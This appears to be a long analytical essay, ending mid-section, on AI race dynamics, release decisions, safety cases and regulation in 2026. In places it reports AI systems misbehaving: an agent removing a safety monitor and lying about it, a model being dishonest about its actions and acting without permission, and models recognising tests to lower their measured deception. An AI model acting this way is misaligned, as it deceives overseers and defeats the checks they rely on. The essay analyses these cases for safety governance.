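*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show how rivals can push each other into taking more risk. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, a system powerful enough to change society as a whole. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper about sharing the profits of such a system, sets out the model's assumptions.

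Each of n teams has a capability c between 0 and μ, which represents how fast it could work if it took no precautions. The team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which can be read as the chance that its system avoids disaster. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is

score = c − s.

The team with the highest score wins, but if its system then causes a disaster, every team gets nothing. Ability mostly decides the race when the parameter μ is large, but a weak team can win by dropping its precautions when μ is small.

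The original model also varies how much the teams mind losing to each other. In the simplest case, a losing team gets nothing, and how much risk the teams take depends on what they know.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, which is worth s × d/μ. But it also becomes less likely to survive its own victory, which costs it d/n. The gain and the loss balance at

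s = μ/n,

or at full safety if μ/n is more than 1. A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/n by similar reasoning, again up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the second-placed team will give up all its precautions to catch up, since it gets nothing by losing. The leader can then afford only as much safety as it has lead:

s = c₁ − c₂, up to 1,

where c₁ and c₂ are the two highest capabilities. The more teams there are, the closer the second is likely to be to the first.

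The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 4 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 4.

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams, and also when teams know more about their positions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the second result surprising. It arises because a team that doesn't know its position might be well ahead, so cutting precautions could add risk without any benefit, whereas two teams that know they are close both have reason to cut them. Disaster is also more likely when ability matters less. With μ at 1, even two fully informed teams have a 67% chance of disaster.

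### Where the race model fits badly

Commercial model releases differ from this race, which happens once and has one winner. First place on Epoch's index changes hands every few weeks, and trailing companies still sell plenty, so losing is much less bad than the simple case assumes. If a losing team kept half the prize, a leader with the same advantage could maintain twice as much safety.

The model would fit better if one company's lead became permanent, for example because its AI began improving itself faster than anyone could follow. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to do much of its research.

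The race model also assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally, but a coding agent that deletes a customer's database mostly hurts that customer and the company that sold the agent. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a different model, in which teams that ignore safety move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves. That model may be more accurate for everyday alignment failures, and it gives companies more reason to be careful. A failure like the break-in at Hugging Face, which damaged a company that had no part in the test, falls between the two models.

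Timing is also missing from the race model, since each team chooses its safety level once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) treats the moment of release as the choice. Suppose a launch will earn π a year, the company discounts future money at a rate r, and λ is the yearly chance of a disaster that ends the profits. The launch is then worth

π / (r + λ).

Waiting is worthwhile if it reduces r + λ by a larger percentage than it reduces π. If r is 10% and another month of work would lower λ from 5% to 4.5%, the launch would be worth about 3.4% more with π unchanged, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces profits by less than about 3.3%. As in the first calculation, the company counts only disasters that would end its own profits.

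*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a catastrophe, however large, doesn't stop companies from racing. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, a company that holds back will suffer the catastrophe anyway and lose the market too, so the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to its decision.

This argument assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever the company does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and isn't in the racer's own interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that countries could agree on a moratorium out of self-interest. The price cuts and launches of 2026 show that AI companies watch each other closely, which would help any agreement between them to hold. So far, though, they have mostly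 responded to each other by speeding up.

### When caution pays

The race model also assumes that safety only slows a company down, but customers may pay for safety. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for agents, because a firm that lets an agent run its accounts will lose money if the agent lies about what it has done.

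OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best example of caution and profit favoring the same choice. The model was dishonest with users about its actions more often than GPT-6 Astra, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for its users. In the calculation at the start, a fault like this raises L. It also lowers C, because a company gives up less by delaying a product that people would dislike.

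However, customers punish only the faults they notice. They would soon complain about an agent that ignored its instructions every day, but probably not about flattery, and they would never see sabotage inside the developer's own company. A very rare fault that could do great damage might not affect sales until it happened. Commercial pressure therefore helps most with frequent, annoying failures, which tests before release are also best at finding.

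*7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that many of the company's customers have no long-term contract and could stop spending at any time. They can leave quickly if a model proves harmful, but they can just as quickly move to a rival whose model came out first.

Courts can make a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. Anthropic's prospectus lists product liability and damage to its reputation among its risks. Amodei wants new AI laws to leave existing liability intact, so that a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. He doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety, and thezvi agrees that it's vital but insufficient.

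The threat of a lawsuit may not deter a company from releasing a model too early. Someone harmed by the model has to discover the harm, trace it to the model and show that the company was careless. A company that ran the same tests as everyone else might owe nothing for a failure that those tests missed. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat weakens once the possible damage exceeds that amount.

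Some outsiders think AI companies would profit from slowing down. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, points out in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, which cost billions of dollars to train. Companies could earn more by selling what they already have. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of revenue from models under six months old, because a small share of customers can provide most of the revenue. In an index by the finance company Ramp, which PYMNTS also cites, the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of the model companies' business revenue. Those businesses may not want to wait for the next model, even though most customers could.

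Even if Mikhailov is right, her argument applies mainly to a slowdown by the whole industry. If one company stops alone, it saves the cost of training but may lose its biggest customers to a competitor that carries on.

### Whether competition can raise standards

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, a company shows that a responsible practice can work, publishes its methods and attracts people who care about the practice. Its rivals then copy it to avoid losing out. He distinguishes this from racing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

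Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

Skilled researchers are scarce, and many of them seem to care about safety. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for the industry to be able to control its pace, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But Amodei is the only source for the account of how recruits change other companies' behaviour. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression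 of what recruits value.

Embedded evaluators are a fair test of the argument. Anthropic made a promise about them, and OpenAI quickly followed with a weaker one. Rivals probably copy a practice most readily when it is visible and cheap. An extra month of testing is expensive, and recruits and customers can't easily see it.

Some researchers outside Anthropic have come round to Amodei's view. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026), the computer scientist David Bau writes that the idea had always sounded a little odd and rather convenient to him. He changed his mind in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to defenders of computer systems instead of selling it to everyone. Bau thought OpenAI had nothing at stake when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, whereas Anthropic was giving up real money. He also expected Wall Street to press for an end to such restraint.

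### Anthropic's six-week delay

That pressure became more direct when Anthropic listed its shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81.3 billion, the largest listing on record. Investors can't order Anthropic to hurry, because a special share gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and pay staff in shares.

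On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. He said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

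Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical employees from the teams that train and run its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, are now following them. The company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Two of its changes relate more directly to alignment failures. It is improving the tasks and data used in training, and before adopting a major change to a model's design, it will check whether the change makes the model harder to monitor.

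News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay to training, although its headline refers to a release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports only a delay to training and notes that the models already on sale remain available. Scripps News reports both a later start to training and a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

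The essay describes two measures, and Scripps News is right to report both. The first delays the start of pretraining for a future model. The second, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, holds back the general release of some newer models until the filters against misuse improve. That hold mainly addresses misuse by users, so only the training delay was partly meant to prevent alignment failures.

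A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if the lead in AI usually lasts about seven weeks. Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. But no outsider can check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied.

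The prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed that Anthropic was putting off pretraining for more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic said there that it was protecting its weights and intellectual property from theft, and warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Presumably this is the same delay, and Anthropic added better alignment as a second reason in November. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble.

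#### Why one day's share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but several other things could also have moved the price. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Nolan also mentions rumours from the weekend before that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption.

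The share price was also very volatile. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a first price of $111.50 on 19 November, a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a close of $121.04 on 3 December. The share gained 64% in the eight days after its low, so a 16% gain in one day could easily happen even if no investor cared about a training schedule.

The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. At the share count behind Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, the rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, nearly four times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A six-week delay that investors could already have read about in October is unlikely to be worth that much.

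We can't isolate the essay's effect on the share price by simply subtracting the effect of index-fund buying. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 index, despite similar forced buying. Tech Trenches concludes that the market didn't treat the six weeks as a cost. Even that goes a little too far, since investors may have disliked the delay while something else pushed the price up. Learning how investors judge caution would require many such announcements, ideally on days when nothing else was affecting the price.

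### Do careful companies speed up the race?

Anthropic's critics argue that it has helped to create the pressure it complains about, because building some of the strongest models forces its rivals to move faster. They say its safety practices don't make up for this. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its listing. Some of them argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A few days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

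thezvi puts the objection in terms of Amodei's own theory. Anthropic is running two races, one to build the most powerful AI and one to set the best standards, and it draws other companies into both. If the best standards are still far too low, as thezvi believes, then the bargain is a bad one. Amodei also accepts that a company can raise standards to some extent without being in the lead, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

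Amodei says there is a real tension, because leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He argues that several companies can build powerful AI, so the risks depend on how they do it, and that Anthropic's existence reduces the total risk. He thinks a complete stop is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that the company held Mythos back from February to June and so probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

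Both sides make claims about a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. OpenAI and Google would surely have competed with each other anyway, so Anthropic didn't start the race. But in the race model, adding a capable team usually shrinks the leader's margin, which gives the critics some support. To outweigh this, Anthropic would have to make the other teams noticeably safer. There is little evidence that it does, apart from OpenAI's partial copy of its embedded evaluators.

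The model also suggests that a careful company should use its lead to work on safety. thezvi made a similar proposal in September, after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra and left Anthropic with what he considered the strongest model. He suggested that Anthropic release no new top model until about the end of the year unless a rival caught up or OpenAI released its next upgrade. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares went on sale.

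## Deciding to release or hold back

After testing, someone at the company has to decide whether the results are good enough to release the model. They can compare the results with a limit the company set beforehand or with the previous model's results, or cite them as evidence in a written argument that the release is safe. Pressure to meet a launch date can distort each of these methods in a different way.

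### Limits set before the tests

In an if-then commitment, a company states in advance how it will respond to a certain test result, for example by holding a model back until it has better safeguards. The company sets the limit before it knows how the model will score, and before a planned launch gives it a reason to choose a looser one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any of these areas needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them even during development. OpenAI's safety advisers can object to a release, but its leaders can overrule them.

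The cybersecurity limit held up some work on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then extended its strictest monitoring rules to all of Astra's tool use. Later that month, according to OpenAI, a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests were still on hold because their computing environments didn't yet meet the new security standard.

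OpenAI's framework had no comparable limit for misalignment, such as a level of deception at which the company would have to hold a model back. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards didn't yet meet those conditions, so OpenAI listed them as research subjects instead. Part of the difficulty is surely measurement, because testers can count the attacks a model completes, but a model that recognises tests can lower its own deception score.

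Some limits are also much vaguer than others. METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative limits because they are more flexible. Qualitative limits are easier to apply to an unfamiliar model, but a developer can also reinterpret them more easily when a result is inconvenient.

Under a deadline, a company may in effect move its limit after seeing a test result. Suppose it has promised to hold back any model that tries to get around a barrier in more than 10% of test runs, and a week before launch the new model scores 12%. Someone argues that two of the scenarios were unrealistic. Without them the score is 9%, and the company launches the model. The argument may be right, but nobody would have looked for unrealistic scenarios if the first score had been 8%.

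There is a respectable case for changing limits. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that research could take decades to produce mature risk management for AI. He would rather companies publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics worry less about the rigour of the first version and more about how often companies revise it and whether they settle the questions they left open. This is a reasonable argument for revising rules between models, but a poor defence of revising them while a particular model is waiting for approval.

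### Comparison with the previous model

Tests can be less accurate and still be useful for comparing a new model with the previous one. Both models go through the same scenarios and the same grader, so a grader that misses half of all lies may still correctly show which model lies more. The people who ran the tests are in the best position to object to a release decision, because they know both sets of results and how far to trust them.

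The danger is that standards slip a little with each release. Suppose a company accepts any model that misbehaves up to 10% more often than the last one, because a difference that small could be chance. After seven releases, the rate could be

1.1^7 ≈ 1.95

times what it was at the start. If each release followed the last by ten weeks, as Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol, that would take about 16 months. A deadline makes the slide more likely, because it takes many more test runs to show that a small increase is real. Companies can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed older one.

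### Safety cases

A safety case gives reviewers an argument to examine as well as a score. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should be a "clear and checkable argument" that ideally puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full version could run to hundreds of pages.

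To show that a model can safely help with its research, a company might argue that the model has no tendency to sabotage the work, and that even if it did, the company's monitors would catch it before it did serious damage. The two claims need different evidence, and a critic can attack whichever is weaker. For instance, if the monitors have only been tested against clumsy sabotage, the second claim is weak for a capable model.

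*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. OpenAI doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. AI developers lack the long record of failures that aircraft engineers can start from, and a model's most important failures may be ones that nobody has identified.

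A safety case goes wrong when its writers start from the conclusion, which is a risk because they often want the launch to go ahead and they choose which evidence to include. Reviewers who receive several hundred pages two days before launch can do little more than check for obvious omissions. Outside criticism may also come too late, as METR's did, three months after Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

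#### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should need safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. According to thezvi's outline of the guidelines, staff would also record dissents in "pre-mortems", which describe before a run how it might go wrong.

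Several of the technical rules address problems that OpenAI had already encountered. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further progress, and store agents' transcripts in a form that can't be altered. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence.

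By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, whether internal use or public release. The company said these requirements slowed its releases.

thezvi considers the guidelines a good list of aspirations, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would give a veto to the board and to members of the technical staff too, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model attempts or intends something it shouldn't do, even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right for alignment failures, because a blocked attempt shows much the same tendency as a successful one.

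### Why OpenAI released one Astra and cancelled the next

In early September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, although it had found that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's. Later that month, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in alignment tests.

#### GPT-6 Astra

The main argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra was that it misbehaved less than Sol in OpenAI's own tests, including the replayed coding tasks. OpenAI published a lot of evidence, some of it unflattering, such as Apollo's warning about the low rates of misbehaviour and OpenAI's finding that monitors could miss sabotage.

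Outsiders still can't repeat the most important comparison, because the coding tasks came from OpenAI's private records. They also can't see how the company's leaders weighed a lower rate of misbehaviour against a reduced ability to detect it. This is the hardest part of the decision to judge, because the lower rate is less certain when misbehaviour is harder to detect.

Within days of the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This shows that a senior figure at the company thought the safety margin was thin, though it doesn't strictly contradict the decision to release Astra, because "for much longer" leaves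 room for one more model. In October, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The account of why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra comes mostly from an interview that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. In the passages thezvi quotes, she says the model was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra, was more inclined to go ahead without permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Researchers inside the company had raised these concerns during testing, and its leaders accepted them.

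OpenAI dropped the release but kept the base model, which it hoped to train further with reinforcement learning and use for later versions of GPT-6. In November the company cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards, which sounds more like a delay than a cancellation.

The interview passages contain no failure rates, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra misled users 5% more often than its predecessor or five times as often. People outside OpenAI also can't judge how much the decision was based on safety rather than on the prospect of an unpopular product, since the same faults would have caused both problems. OpenAI gave the public much more evidence about the model it released than about the one it held back. This is normal, because a system card accompanies a release, but other developers might learn more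 from a detailed account of the model that failed.

#### Whether the two decisions were consistent

Both decisions fit a simple rule of releasing the new model if it misbehaves less than the old one in tests and holding it back if it misbehaves more. That rule doesn't account for how far the tests can be trusted. GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was being tested more often than Sol did and revealed less in its reasoning, and either difference could have lowered its measured rate of misbehaviour without improving its conduct.

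If that happened, GPT-6.1 Astra was compared with an unrealistically good score. It may have been no worse than its predecessor and just easier to catch, but it's at least as likely that it really was worse. An outsider would need to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra recognised tests and how readable its reasoning was to tell which is true. A safer rule would be to require stronger evidence of good behaviour whenever a new model is harder to monitor than the last.

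### Promises that changed

Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to stop developing models if safeguards were inadequate. The version METR examined in December 2025 matched each capability threshold with required safeguards and set conditions for halting development. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

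Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a company without a lead stops alone, its rivals will continue and the world will get their models instead. The race model in the last section partly supports this, since a leader in that model can be only as cautious as its lead allows without falling behind. But the change also removed the pledge in close races, where companies have the strongest reason to neglect safety. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

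The company nevertheless put off training its next model in November 2026, when no pledge required it to. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can, or how he would find out if he were wrong. With a written threshold, outsiders would at least know what evidence should change his mind.

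Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the current wording, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

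OpenAI's duty to announce any change is the most useful of these commitments, because outsiders can check whether the company has met it. The promise to remain more protective than the rival is worth less if the rival has almost no protections. Anthropic's rule and OpenAI's clause differ in detail, but both make a company's caution depend partly on what its competitors do.

### What outside rules can stop

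According to the text METR quotes, California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law sets no safety standard that a model must meet. The law can therefore delay a release only if the developer's own framework would. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the $150 million that a week's delay cost the company in the last section's example.

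Companies must follow what they publish under this law, so they have a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) describes its Frontier Governance Framework as an account of how its practices fit the new laws, while its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond them. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to thezvi, this shows that a company will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to.

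SB 53 also focuses less on training than on release. OpenAI's compliance document covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally, where the concern is that they might evade oversight. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called for California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation as well.

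The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as transparency bills. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it couldn't have affected any release in 2026.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, fine its developer and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so these powers are more likely to end a bad release than to prevent one.

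The voluntary code that accompanies the Act comes closer to a rule about alignment. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They base these tiers on capabilities but may also use a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A developer could set a limit on deception, but the code doesn't require it.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Can it delay a release? |
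|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | There is no approval before release, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | In force | Only if the developer's own published framework would |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, it mainly requires disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency bill | No, it mainly requires disclosure |
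| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No, it is voluntary |

President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might persuade a company to delay a release, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

A court might still stop a company by another route. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its guardrails. thezvi isn't sure that the case has merit, and the attorney general's complaints cover much more than alignment. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

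#### A government test that runs out of time

A mandatory test before release can also leave the final decision with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate new models but couldn't block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

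The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it could test four models at once, taking 30 days over each, and eight arrived in the same month with a 30-day deadline, it would have to rush all the tests or leave half the models untested. Developers could benefit from either outcome without breaking any rule.

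### Amodei's proposal: power to block a model

In June 2026 Amodei called for rules like those for aircraft, under which the government could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Anthropic's accompanying framework would have applied only to developers that trained models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

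In his November essay, Amodei goes further and proposes that the government also be able to intervene before release. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the plan. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers including loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could then block a release, a training run or internal use, provided it followed a defined administrative process. KTVU quotes Amodei as also proposing to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

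Amodei also wants a legal waiting period before a new model may help develop its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a proposed length of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days. Two or three months would be long enough for the 30-day testing schedule described earlier, including a retest after repairs. However, the wait would apply to the model's use in AI research and wouldn't by itself delay a public release.

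#### Objections to the plan

thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that it has enough force. He thinks a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid, and that mandatory tests achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. The power to block supplies a consequence, but someone still has to define "unacceptable risk". If the law does so only for hacking and biological weapons, a regulator might have no grounds to stop a model that deceives its users.

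Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries instead that the regulator would be a single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules to keep out competitors. Exempting small developers would spare them the cost of compliance, but wouldn't stop the largest companies from shaping the standards. An appeals process and published reasons for each decision would help with both concerns.

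Hot Air takes the self-interest argument much further, claiming that the plan would give evaluators with ties to Anthropic control of the industry. The article offers little evidence for such a broad claim. But conflicts of interest are a real problem, as the criticism of Accenture and METR shows, and a law could set rules against them.

Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a complete halt. Under a ban, officials would not have to decide which superintelligent models were safe, but they would still have to decide which models were too powerful and measure this before anyone finished building one.

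### OpenAI's proposal: shared limits on capability

On 22 November, Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leaders, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone he suggested was a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought.

He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test passage, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Averaging over N tokens gives the log-perplexity,

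L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity itself is e^L. Better predictions give a lower L. A model with a log-perplexity of L gives the right token a typical probability of e^(−L), in the sense of a geometric mean.

The Vanguard USA reports the figures OpenAI published. The last column converts them, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms as in the formula.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
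|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects more new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

These small differences accompany very large changes in ability, so a limit would need precise measurement. That is difficult across companies because OpenAI calculated its figures on its own private code, and a rival using different text would get different numbers for the same model. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the range at the bottom of the table is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants the industry to adopt. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date for it.

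Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop at the agreed perplexity limit and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI's agents learned to break into other systems. Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's intentions. If OpenAI retrains the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra into an honest version, the base model's perplexity won't change.

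The proposal makes more sense if perplexity only determines when a company must show better safeguards, and other tests determine whether it has them. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a similar scheme. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold should focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A strict version of that rule, applied in August, might have delayed GPT-6 Astra.

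Altman and Brockman also want common standards because caution is expensive for a company acting alone. They cite OpenAI's September pause, which lasted 11 days, according to ITHome. But InfoCom, a Greek technology site, notes that their post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. In late November, The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to Pachocki's plan.

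Without enforcement, each company could abandon a shared limit when a rival did, which is also the weakness of the companies' existing promises. Amodei's plan has an enforcer but needs Congress to pass a law. Do Rosario reports that Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, while the Democrats' gains in the November elections could bring new attempts to regulate it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, which thezvi expects by early 2027.

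## Releasing in stages, watching and withdrawing

A company can limit the damage from a mistaken release by releasing the model in stages. How well this works depends on who the first users are, what the company measures and how fast it can withdraw the model.

### How a staged release works

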